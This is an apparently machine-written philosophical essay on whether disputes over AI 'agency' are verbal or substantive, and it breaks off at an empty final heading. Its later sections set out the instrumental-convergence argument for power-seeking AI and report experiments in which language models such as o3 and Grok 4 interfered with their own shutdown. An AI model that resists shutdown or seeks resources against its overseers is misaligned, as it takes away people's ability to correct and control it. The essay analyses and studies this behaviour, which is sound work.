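# Whether the dispute over AI agency is about words or about facts that matter for safety

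## The dispute, and how to tell a quarrel over words from one over facts

Companies use the term "AI agent" for products in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model receives a task and some tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or a car's steering, and chooses its own steps. People disagree about how literally to take the name. Some hold that such systems really do things and pursue goals. Others hold that only the people behind the systems do anything, and that "agent" is a figure of speech. People also disagree about whether this matters. The dispute may be only about words, with no bearing on the facts about risk, or it may involve real differences about what the systems will do, how to make them safe and who must answer for harm.

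In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton apply the word "agent" broadly. They treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: how far a system can represent its surroundings, direct itself at goals, assign expected values to possible actions, choose among them, plan, learn from the gap between expectation and outcome, and do all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up scores low on this scheme, as does a sponge larva, which can swim toward light and find a spot on a reef. But they see "little theoretical or practical reason to deny the larva or the vacuum some title" to the name of agent, because the best explanation of either one's behavior is that it uses what it senses to get a task done. A grain of sand in a current may follow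 the same path, but nobody would explain its movement that way. Chai and Railton also see a practical stake, because "with autonomy comes a reduction of human control or oversight".

The case for withholding the word starts from a stricter standard with a long history in the philosophy of action. The philosopher Donald Davidson took agency to be essentially intentional action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. In the encyclopedia's fuller account of human action, a person commonly pursues a goal he has adopted "on the basis of an overall practical assessment of his options and opportunities". A driverless taxi seems to fail that standard, because the passenger picked the destination and the taxi worked out the turns. People who reason this way will say that the taxi has no ends of its own, and that it "wants" to reach the station only in the sense that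 a river "wants" to reach the sea.

Chai and Railton accept the fact behind this objection. They write that, for now, the people who operate AI systems mostly set the goals, and the systems are free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. So two people can agree on everything the taxi does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. That is at least a reason to suspect that they disagree only about the word "agent".

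### Verbal disputes

William James's *Pragmatism* (1907) contains philosophers' standard example of a quarrel over words. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk always stays between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James replied that it depends on what "go round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, then the south, then the west, the man does go round it. If it means being first in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole way. Once these meanings are distinguished, James wrote, "there is no occasion for any farther dispute."

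*Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it. A rough test is whether the parties, if reasonable, would agree on the sentence once they agreed on what the word means. Chalmers's slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, give two contrasting examples. People who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree on whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on the meaning of "killed" may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

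A dispute can be verbal even when both sides mean the same thing by the same word, as an example from *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (Knoll, 2021) helps to show. Anna, a German speaker, thinks that the English word "billion" stands for a million, so she says that one billion is 10⁶. Ben, who knows that it stands for 10⁹, objects. If Anna is trying to speak ordinary English, then on many theories of meaning her word means just what Ben's does and her statement is false, even though the two don't disagree about any number.

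Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects that Chalmers's definition requires speakers to hold beliefs, at least tacit ones, about what their words mean, whereas evidence from child development suggests that people learn to use language before they can make judgements about it. Chalmers anticipated a version of this worry. For readers who share it, he offers the rough check, which requires no such beliefs and is adequate for the cases here.

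Two consequences of the definition bear directly on AI. The first is that no sentence is verbal in itself. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and on what else they agree about, so "this system is an agent" could be a verbal matter between two engineers who have read the same test results and a factual one between an engineer and a customer who hasn't. The other is that a dispute can be partly verbal, with a real disagreement tangled up in a difference of usage. (Agreement can mislead in the same way. Two people may both nod at "it's only a tool" and expect quite different things from the tool.)

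A *verbal dispute* is one that arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means. It is a *merely verbal dispute* if, in addition, nothing that matters for the subject depends on how the word is used. In a *substantive dispute*, the parties would still disagree if they stopped using the contested word, because they differ about facts, predictions or what ought to be done.

Knoll warns that finding two people to be talking past each other reveals something about them, but does not show that the question they thought they were discussing is empty. There are facts about how many zeros a billion has, even if Anna and Ben were talking past each other. In the same way, two people could argue at cross purposes about what an AI system "wants" and leave a good question about its behaviour unanswered.

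### The method of elimination

Asking the parties for definitions is often a poor way to tell whether a dispute is about words or facts, since people are bad at defining the words they use. Chalmers proposes a test that doesn't need definitions, the *method of elimination*. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This new disagreement must be part of the old one and must not itself be verbal. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was at least partly substantive, or is closely related to a substantive one. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, with one exception discussed below.

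Chalmers applies this test to the question of whether O. J. Simpson, the American football player whom a jury acquitted in 1995, was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", people can still disagree about the facts, such as whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. It is much harder to find a remaining disagreement in the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet. Both sides know its size and orbit. They may disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but that bears on Pluto only through what "planet" ought to mean, and Chalmers does not count disagreements of that sort.

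The new disagreement must be part of the old one, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Two people who argue about AI agency may also disagree about taxes, but that disagreement is not part of their dispute about agency. Chalmers's working rule is that the new dispute is part of the old one if agreeing that the new sentence is true would lead the parties to agree that the old one is true, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to agree that the old one is false. He also advises forbidding acknowledged synonyms and cognates along with the word itself, since giving up "agent" achieves little if the parties keep "acts". If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they can forbid that too and repeat the process.

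The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, but that would not show they had none. English has more moral words, but Chalmers thinks a few of its concepts are so basic that only close cognates can express them. His slides list the moral "ought" and consciousness (there being something it is like to be a creature) as candidates. Two people might agree on everything else about a mouse and still disagree about whether it is conscious, and he would call that disagreement bedrock.

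A critic who says that a machine cannot be an agent because it is not conscious may have a real disagreement with the other side that no rewording will reveal, so the test should not be taken to show that they differ only over words. But the critic still has to say whether the lack of consciousness makes any difference to what the machine will do. The word "ought" is allowed to stay, so a question such as "who ought to pay for the damage?" may remain after the rewording.

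One variant, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, suits disputes of the form "what is X?". Suppose one person says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom", call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂, and see whether they still disagree. If one thinks that nobody is morally responsible without freedom₂ and the other thinks that freedom₁ is enough, they have a real dispute, which is now clearer. If they agree that freedom₁ supports a modest sort of responsibility and that freedom₂ would support a stronger sort if anyone had it, then they were only disagreeing about the word "freedom".

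People who go through this exercise sometimes say they still disagree about which of the two *really is* freedom. Chalmers finds it hard to see what they could be disagreeing about. It might be how English speakers use the word, which linguists or psychologists can study. But if both sides already agree about everything that freedom₁ and freedom₂ can and cannot do, nothing else about freedom depends on the answer. He would rather ask what role we want freedom to play, and then look for whatever can play it.

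### When the word itself is worth fighting over

Chalmers notes that some verbal disputes are not merely verbal, because something important depends on which word applies. Whether a killing counts as "murder" may be, in some sense, a question about a word, but the law attaches a punishment to that word, so the answer changes somebody's life. The same is true of contracts. In a Monty Python sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting mere contradiction. The two men may be having a verbal dispute about "argument", but the answer affects whether he got what he paid for. Strong connotations can matter as much as laws. Even if a philosopher carefully distinguishes senses of "torture" or "terrorism", the public's attitude to an act will still depend heavily on whether it gets the label.

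Miranda Vilchis (2021), in *More than merely verbal disputes*, goes further by allowing that a verbal dispute can be substantive when the term is itself the topic. The vocabulary fixed above draws the line elsewhere, but the cases are much the same, so arguing over the word "substantive" would itself be a verbal dispute.

People who agree on the facts may still argue over a word because they disagree about how it should be used. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. Suppose two cooks taste the same chili, and one says it is spicy while the other says it isn't. They may agree exactly on how it tastes. But in most kitchens, nobody adds more chilies once everyone calls the dish spicy, so the cooks are negotiating whether to add more. Plunkett and Sundell take another case from a sports radio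 debate about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew the horse's speed and record. They disagreed about how to use "athlete", and this probably mattered to them because they had different views about whether a horse deserves that sort of honour.

Plunkett and Sundell's later paper, *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), sharpens the idea. Some arguments that people have through their use of a word are about how others actually use it, and a dictionary or a survey might settle those. In a metalinguistic negotiation, the speakers disagree about how people *should* use the word. They seldom say so, and instead put forward their view by using the word their way.

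Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. If that is right, it would be a mistake to treat an argument about who deserves blame as merely an argument over a word. Plunkett and Sundell themselves separate the immediate topic of a dispute (how to use "athlete") from the reason people care about it (whether horses merit praise). In practice, the method of elimination can handle both points. If the two sides stop using the word, any disagreement about blame or praise should come out in its own terms, and whatever dispute remains after that is over the label.

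### Four senses of agency

The subscript gambit needs some subscripts, and four will cover most of what people mean when they argue about whether AI systems are agents.

In the *product sense*, an AI agent is a model that is given a task and tools and chooses its own steps. Whether something is an agent in this sense depends on how its makers built it, and is rarely hard to tell.

In the *goal-directed sense*, a system has agency if the best way to predict its behaviour is to suppose that it selects its actions for their effect on some outcome. If a taxi's usual street is closed, anyone who knows the destination can predict that the taxi will find another way there. This sense roughly corresponds to purposeful activity that is more than reflex but less than intentional action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example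 of a spider. Researchers have tried to define this sense formally.

The *own-goals sense* also requires the capacity to originate one's own ends, not just pursue ends set by others. The taxi has a good deal of goal-directed agency but, on the description both sides accept, little or none of this kind. Chai and Railton point out that nothing in the general idea of agency requires someone else to supply the goals, and that agents in nature, including humans, form and revise their final ends as well as their plans. Whether AI systems will come to do so is a question of fact, and its answer is more open than for any other sense of agency.

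In the *legal sense*, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, the principal, with legal effects for the principal. Someone who bids at an auction for an absent collector is such an agent, and the collector must pay. An agent in this sense is more or less expected to have no goals of their own in the matter. So a person who says "it's an agent, so the company isn't responsible" and a lawyer who says "it's an agent, so the company is" could be using the same word to reach opposite conclusions, though neither has said anything about how the system behaves.

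### What it takes to do something

"Do" is as hard to define as "agent", and most later philosophers start from Davidson's account of it. On that account, a person does something if what happened was intentional under at least one description. Suppose a man deliberately empties his cup, thinking it holds tea, when it holds coffee. He does not intend to spill coffee, but spilling it is still something he does, because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which he does intend. If somebody had jogged his elbow instead, the coffee would still have spilled, but spilling it would not have been something he did.

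This lets us describe one act by its consequences. In another of Davidson's examples, a man moves his finger, flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counts one action here and four descriptions of it, each reaching further along the chain of effects. Philosophers follow Joel Feinberg in calling this the accordion effect, because the description of what somebody did can be stretched or squeezed. Davidson considers it a mark of agency. He took "the ball broke the window" as a short way of saying that the ball's movement caused the breaking, with no intention on the ball's part.

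Others use the word "agent" more broadly. In *Agents and Their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman begin by describing an agent as something or someone that makes things happen. They note that everyday talk extends this to plants and even to inanimate things, as when we say that oxygen rusts iron or speak of cleaning agents. A machine plainly does things in this sense, but in Davidson's sense it does them only if it has intentions. People can follow either usage and still agree about what oxygen does to iron.

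### An invented case: the broken vase

In a made-up example, Ruth switches on her robot vacuum cleaner and leaves the house. The robot bumps a small table, and her lodger's vase falls off and breaks. Two friends, Ines and Tom, watch a recording of what happened. Ines says the robot broke the vase. Tom says Ruth broke it, since the robot is just a machine that she switched on.

Suppose Ines and Tom may not use "broke", "did", "acted" or "agent", and they now agree on everything they can still say. They agree that the robot's movement knocked the table, that it had no means of detecting the vase, that Ruth pressed the start button on purpose with no thought of the vase, and that she ought to buy her lodger a new one. Then their dispute was merely verbal, and both were right in different senses of "broke", which we can separate with subscripts. Let broke₁ mean "moved in a way that caused the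 breaking", and let broke₂ mean "did something on purpose that had the breaking among its effects". The robot broke₁ the vase, as a ball might break a window. Ruth broke₂ it because, as Davidson argues, her pressing the button can be redescribed as her breaking the vase, even though she never meant to break it.

But Ines and Tom could say the same two sentences and really disagree. Perhaps Ines thinks the machine learns from its collisions and will steer round that table tomorrow, while Tom thinks it follows a fixed pattern and will hit the table again. They can test this by putting a plastic bottle where the vase stood. Their disagreement about learning is part of the original dispute only if the result would also change their views on the original question. If Ines would still say "the robot broke it" however the machine behaved, the disagreement about learning is a separate one, though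 still the more useful of the two. They might also disagree about the remedy, with Ines wanting a better sensor and Tom wanting Ruth to clear the floor first. Or they might agree on all of that and disagree about who should pay, with Ines saying the manufacturer and Tom saying Ruth. That disagreement is just as substantive, although no experiment with a bottle will settle it.

Suppose an insurance policy covers breakages "by a member of the household" and excludes breakages "by an appliance". Ines and Tom can agree about every movement of the machine and about what Ruth could have foreseen, so their dispute is verbal. The lodger still has good reason to care which of their sentences the insurer accepts, because the payout depends on it. If the policy is unclear, and they argue about how an insurer ought to read "by an appliance" when somebody switched the appliance on, they are in a metalinguistic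 negotiation.

The cases that follow involve larger systems and worse damage than a vase, but the questions are the same. With the contested word removed:

- Do the parties still differ about what the system will do?
- Do they still differ about what would make it safer?
- Do they still differ about who should answer for harm?

And if they don't, does some rule or some audience attach consequences to the word?

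## Whether a chess program wants to win

A chess program running on an ordinary laptop will beat almost anyone. It works through its possible moves and its opponent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best score. Two spectators could disagree about whether the program wants to win and still both expect it to take an undefended queen and beat its human opponent. If they stopped using the word "want", they would have trouble finding anything about the game to disagree about. One of them may think that wanting requires feeling and that the program feels nothing, but that wouldn't make the program any easier to beat.

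Some people who worry about advanced AI conclude from this that if an AI system ever beat humanity in a contest for control of the world, it would be no comfort to learn that the system hadn't "really" wanted anything. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, argue that building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would lead to human extinction. A description of the book compares the contest between humanity and such an AI to chess games between the world's best players and software, which the software now wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president.

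*Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, defines "want" so that the book's argument doesn't depend on the dispute over the word. An AI that wants something, in this sense, will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. It may or may not have human-style desires or feelings. This definition is close to agency in the goal-directed sense, with somewhat more emphasis on persistence.

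The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025), in *Computers Don't Want*, objects that the book first reasons about AI as though it had desires and then, a chapter later, treats it as having them. He thinks of any computer as a Turing machine, an idealised device that follows simple instructions while reading from and writing to a memory. Such a device can behave in very complicated ways, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. But Fortnow denies that our failure to understand a program is evidence that it has desires, and he attributes apparently goal-oriented behaviour to training. A reader asked in the comments whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computing. If they don't, following instructions doesn't rule out having goals.

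Part of this dispute is verbal. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree that the behaviour comes from training, since their definition doesn't mention where it comes from. But Fortnow also worries less about hostile AI than about people misusing AI or trusting it too much, which is a disagreement about what is likely to happen. His point about training doesn't support that view, because a system that steered around every obstacle, including its owners, would be the same problem for them whatever caused the behaviour.

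### Submarines and the intentional stance

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984), in *The threats to computing science*, compared the question of whether machines can think to "the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine moves through water, but English speakers don't call that swimming. A navy hunting a submarine needs to know its speed and depth, whatever its movement is called.

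People now use Dijkstra's remark to dismiss worries about vocabulary, but his complaint was narrower and was not about danger. He was telling an audience of computer scientists that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had confused a young field about its own subject, which he took to be the design of mechanisms simple enough for their designers to understand. He also thought mental words could do harm, and elsewhere he scolded programmers for describing programs as "wanting to do things", because the habit led them to put themselves in the program's place and follow its execution step by step.

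Unlike Dijkstra, who dismisses the question, the philosopher Daniel Dennett answers it. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses the physics of its parts, which is hopeless for a chess program. The design stance uses what the thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position. A human opponent takes this stance by assuming that the program has seen the threat to its rook and will respond. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, then the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it *really* has them.

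The chess program passes Dennett's test, but only for predicting its chess moves. If somebody reached for the power cable during a game, an observer who thought the program wanted to win as a person might would expect it to try to stop them. It would do nothing, because it can only make legal chess moves and its only information is the position. So the intentional stance works very well for this program in a tiny range of situations and fails in all others. The case for AI risk requires a system for which the stance works over a much larger range.

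### What happened when Wolfram contested the word

Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, did argue about the word in a podcast conversation of more than four hours, released in November 2024. The contents list for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) shows about three minutes on motivation and anthropomorphism, and another twenty or so on whether purposes or mechanisms better explain what AI systems do.

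*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a listener's account that leans towards Yudkowsky, reports that Wolfram began "bogged down in minutia about what 'wanting' is" and whether the word was anthropomorphic. A commenter remembered Yudkowsky as exasperated, like a man who reports a forest fire and is asked to define fire. The two later talked more abstractly about steering towards goals and how dangerous different regions of the space of possible goals would be. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a blogger's notes on the recording, also describes them sometimes talking past each other, then engaging with each other's arguments by the fourth hour.

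Wolfram and Yudkowsky had unintentionally carried out something like Chalmers's method of elimination, and they still disagreed. According to the listener, Wolfram suspected that the full set of possible goals would resemble the full range of mollusc shells, each with some place in its environment. Yudkowsky thinks that most goals would be lethal to humans if a capable enough system pursued them. Both claims can be stated without the word "want", so this part of their dispute was substantive.

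In *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, Wolfram (2016) imagined a box on a desk that thinks as well as any brain and said it would still intrinsically lack "the goals and purposes that we have". Those come from human biology, psychology and history, and he expected people to go on supplying them. This is a claim about agency in the own-goals sense. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it, because a system can steer the world towards an outcome that somebody else chose.

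Yudkowsky does care about some words. MIRI (2025) reports that he objects to the phrase "AI risk", arguing that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were already on course for Earth.

### From pursuing a goal to seeking resources

The chess comparison assumes that people and an AI system will be opponents. The usual argument for this assumption is as follows.

1. Companies will build AI systems that are better than people at tasks such as planning, research, engineering and persuasion.
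2. Some of these systems will be *agents*: they will pursue an outcome across many situations, including ones that their makers didn't foresee.
3. Almost any outcome is easier to bring about with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to bring about once somebody has switched the system off or changed its goal.
4. So a capable system of this kind will tend to gather resources and avoid interruption, unless something in its goal or design prevents it.
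5. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that something will.
6. So people are likely to come into conflict with such a system, and if it is capable enough they will lose.

The word "agent" occurs only in step 2, where we could delete it and keep the description after the colon. The argument doesn't require AI systems to be malicious. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

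Steps 3 and 4 make up what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful for most goals from the claim that highly capable systems will actually pursue it. The chess program shows how the first kind of claim can be true without the second. More computing time would improve its play, so step 3 is true of it, but it never tries to get more because no move it can make would have that effect.

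The listener who wrote up the Wolfram conversation argued with a reader over a harmless-looking goal, making a cell-by-cell copy of a strawberry. The reader pointed out that this would take decades of technical progress and that a nuclear war in the meantime would ruin the project, so a system that wanted to be nearly certain of success might take over the world first. The listener replied that disabling the nuclear weapons would be easier. The reader answered that governments could repair them or build more from their uranium stockpiles, and that any system able to prevent that for decades would already have something close to control of the world.

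The listener still wanted to know what would make a useful system "go that hard". This seems to me the weakest part of the argument.

A system that is content with a good chance of a strawberry has much less reason to take over anything, and steps 1 to 3 don't establish how much certainty a system will demand. Researchers have begun to look for evidence on step 4 by telling models that they will be switched off and watching how the models respond.

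### The charge of equivocation

*Philosophy: Agency*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that pitches for AI safety equivocate, switching between a thin sense of agency and a richer one as if they were the same. In the thin sense, an agent can model the world to some extent, make plans and carry them out. In the richer sense, it can act on a wide variety of things, including other agents, and flexibly adjust what it does in light of a goal. The post says the thin sense "does not ground worries well".

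Subscripts make it easy to see the mistake of confusing two senses of "agent". The chess program is an agent₁ because it has a model of the board and plans its moves. An agent₂ pursues outcomes across many situations, so it has reason to gather resources and avoid interruption. Anyone who drops the subscripts can conclude that the chess program will resist being unplugged, which is absurd. The same reasoning about a language model is just as bad, but the conclusion doesn't sound absurd, so the mistake is easier to miss.

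The post gives no examples of pitches that do this, and more careful versions of the argument don't. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith defines agentic planning fairly thinly, as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His case for danger also requires that the systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power and understand what gaining power would achieve. He treats the claim that they would then seek power in ways nobody intended as a separate premise. Even so, he says muddy abstractions in this area are one of the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead.

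Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the charge differently, by using a demanding definition from the start. They then have to show that future systems will meet it. They claim in *Resources for Chapter 3* that building AIs capable of sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause the AIs to want things". This is somewhat plausible, because hard tasks present obstacles that nobody listed in advance, and a system that stops at each new obstacle won't finish many of those tasks. But the chess program handles every obstacle an opponent can put in its way and no others, so superhuman skill at one task doesn't bring persistence everywhere else. Whether skill at a great many tasks would do so is a factual question about AI systems that a definition of "want" can't settle.

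*AGI isn't just a technology*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), draws a similar line. It credits a chess program with limited agency and reserves "full agency" for something that pursues goals and chooses its own subgoals. But a program that wins a pawn on the way to checkmate also has something like a subgoal, so this line isn't quite right. A better example from the post is a system with the subgoal of stopping people from interfering, which it can have only if it represents people and what they might do to it.

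The comments below the post date from just after AutoGPT, an early attempt to make a language model work by itself, disappointed its users. One commenter saw "a very surprising lack of agency" in language models, and another saw "an enormous amount of agency". The second meant that the models write plans and can operate robots and web browsers. The first accepted that they use the tools people give them, but meant that they show no drive to change the world and "react to stimuli, then go silent again". Much of the disagreement was therefore about words. Companies now sell products that keep a model working through long tasks, so designers choose whether a model falls silent after each reply. Whether a model left running will pursue anything beyond its task is still an open question of fact.

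### Whether agency is a natural kind

A definition can be clear and consistent and still group together things that have little else in common. Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it follows divisions in the world and doesn't just reflect people's interests. Gold is a natural kind, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample knows it for the rest. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is a plant that some gardener wants gone, and learning how one weed spreads tells the gardener little about how others do.

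Some critics think that agency is a category people drew to suit their own concerns, like weeds, rather than a natural kind like gold. The agents we know best are humans and other animals, which have goals but also a fear of death and a single body to protect. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about alternatives to agent-like AI, attributes this combination to evolution, which selected creatures that had to survive to reproduce. AI systems have no such history, he writes, and "could be, yet aren't constrained to be, like us". He adds that models of rational agents have the same problem, because people invented them as idealised models of human beings.

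One reply is that agency is as respectable as many other biological concepts with blurred edges. That may be a good reason to keep the word, but it doesn't show that what is true of animals will be true of software. A better reply is that step 3 of the argument doesn't rely on AI systems being like animals, since a system with no fear of death will still fail to stock the shelves if somebody switches it off on Monday.

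*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, a post prompted by the Wolfram conversation, defends the use of mental terms in serious theories. People predict one another largely by asking what they would do in the other person's place, and the post argues that this can yield real knowledge. But it concedes that "a superintelligence cannot be modeled as a copy of us very well at all". On this view, the most we could predict is that it would face the same physical world and seek things that are useful for almost any goal, so our predictions would depend almost entirely on instrumental convergence.

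Others argue that capable systems will end up alike whatever their origins, because a system that doesn't rank all outcomes on a single scale can be exploited. Suppose a woman has a job as a lawyer at £51,000 a year. She prefers it to the same job at £50,000, but has no preference between either of these and a job as a novelist. Someone could persuade her to swap her present job for the novelist's, and then swap that for the law job at £50,000. She would have lost £1,000 a year through two swaps she didn't object to. But she can prevent this without ranking law against novels, by refusing any swap unless she strictly prefers what she would get. She would then refuse the first swap. So the threat of exploitation doesn't show that every capable system must be a single-minded maximiser, and some could give much less weight to the last fraction of a percent than the strawberry-maker does.

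Another reply to Drexler is that even if AI could take many forms, companies can make money from systems that run a business or complete a project with little supervision, and such systems have to pursue outcomes. Safer forms will help only if somebody builds them and people use them.

### What is left to disagree about

Even without words like "want" and "agent", the parties can disagree about how far a system's goal-directed behaviour extends beyond the situations in which it was learned. Suppose a company trains an AI system to keep a warehouse stocked, and the system learns to find another supplier when one fails and another route when a road closes. Everyone agrees that it acts to keep the shelves full in these situations. They can still disagree about whether it would try to stop a technician from shutting it down for a week.

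Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a sufficiently capable system to find a way around the technician, as it would around a closed road. Someone who thinks its skill is limited to suppliers and roads would expect it to do nothing, like the chess program when someone reaches for the cable. A third person might expect it to help with the shutdown, because its training also rewarded following instructions. These predictions call for different precautions.

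Watching the system deal with suppliers and roads won't tell us which prediction is right, because all three people expect the same behaviour there. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, but measurements taken in familiar situations won't tell us either. To find out, someone has to put the system in a situation like the technician's visit, or learn enough about how it works to predict what it would do there.

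## Experiments on whether models resist being switched off

Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, put language models in a situation much like the technician's visit. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave each model simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that the computer would shut down. It could accept this and leave the remaining problems undone, or interfere with the shutdown and finish them.

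OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs. The researchers next told the models in advance to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models still interfered in some runs. All three were OpenAI *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run that included the instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, with or without the instruction.

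Some readers objected that the models had received conflicting orders, since a model that lets the computer shut down can't finish its problems. So the Palisade team tried four clearer wordings. In the mildest, they told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and in the strongest, they told it that this took priority over all other instructions. Clearer wording lowered the rates of interference, but codex-mini, an OpenAI model for programming, still interfered in 47% of runs under the mildest one. The researchers also moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, which OpenAI trains its models to prioritize over the user's. The models then interfered more often, which the team could not explain.

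### Three descriptions of the same behaviour

Some observers said that the models wanted to survive, others that they were finishing their task, and others that they were playing a role. The first two descriptions both take the intentional stance and differ only in the desire they attribute to the model, but they lead to different predictions about what will happen when somebody changes the instructions. All three descriptions fit the first 79 runs, so anyone who had seen only those runs might have thought the disagreement was only about words.

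Suppose a model interferes with shutdown because it gives weight to its own continued existence. Telling it that shutdown matters more than maths shouldn't make much difference, and it should also resist a shutdown that comes after it has handed in its answers. If it interferes only to finish the problems, it should comply in both cases.

The role-play explanation is that language models learn from text containing many stories in which an AI fights for its life, and may continue a similar scene in the same way. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish compare this to an actor in an improvised scene. If this explanation is right, interference should depend on how closely the wording resembles such a story. One of their readers suggested that the phrase "allow yourself to be shut down" appears almost only in fiction about rogue AI, whereas many kinds of text describe machines shutting down. This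 explanation is the loosest of the three, because almost any effect of wording can be attributed afterwards to a change of role.

### Changing the instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested the first two explanations in July 2025. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that they strengthened the instruction and told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. The models stopped interfering completely. They also didn't interfere when told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. In another version, the shutdown message arrived only after the models had submitted their answers, and again they always complied.

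These results are strong evidence against a strong drive to survive, which should have led the models to resist being wiped. They fit the view that the models were trying to finish their task and had unclear instructions about what took priority. BlueDot, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, sums up the DeepMind argument as "instruction ambiguity, not self-preservation". The experiment can't rule out a weak preference for survival that any clear instruction overrides, because that would have produced the same results. The models may also have suspected that they wouldn't really be wiped.

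A reader of the Palisade post got similar results by rewriting the instructions as a marking scheme. Developers train reasoning models partly on tasks that a program can mark automatically, and the reader guessed that the models were still behaving as though their answers would be marked. Under the new instructions, a model would get points for doing the user's task unless it received a shutdown warning, in which case it would get points only for the shutdown. With these instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, interfered in none of their 100 runs each, and codex-mini interfered in one. The result for o3 is the most informative, because the reader had adjusted the wording by trial and error on the other two models.

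One of Palisade's own variations points the other way. When the researchers warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", every model they tested interfered more often. A drive to survive would explain this, but so would role-play, because the warning could have come from a film. The reader with the marking scheme added a very similar warning and found at most two cases of interference in 100 runs, so the warning seems to have mattered only when the instructions left the conflict unresolved. The Palisade team thought the warning was unrealistic and suspected that the models recognised it as fiction.

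The team hadn't claimed that the models wanted to survive. One of them told a critic that a "survival drive" was only one hypothesis, and that they mostly didn't find it a good explanation. The team and DeepMind disagreed about a narrower question, whether better instructions were enough to remove the behaviour.

Palisade's later paper tested thirteen models. According to Thorstad, the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. When they were told to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, but in only 2% when told that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction.

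The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are what the DeepMind researchers would expect. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for Grok 4, which they hadn't tested. A student who is told to put down her pen when the bell rings, even if she hasn't finished, and keeps writing probably didn't misunderstand. But a drive to survive doesn't seem to explain the fall from 67% to 2% either, because the only thing about the shutdown that changed was its rank among the instructions. Grok 4 seems to have given the task more weight than its instructions did. Users can fix ambiguity by writing more carefully, but a model that gives its task too much weight needs different training.

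### What remained of the dispute

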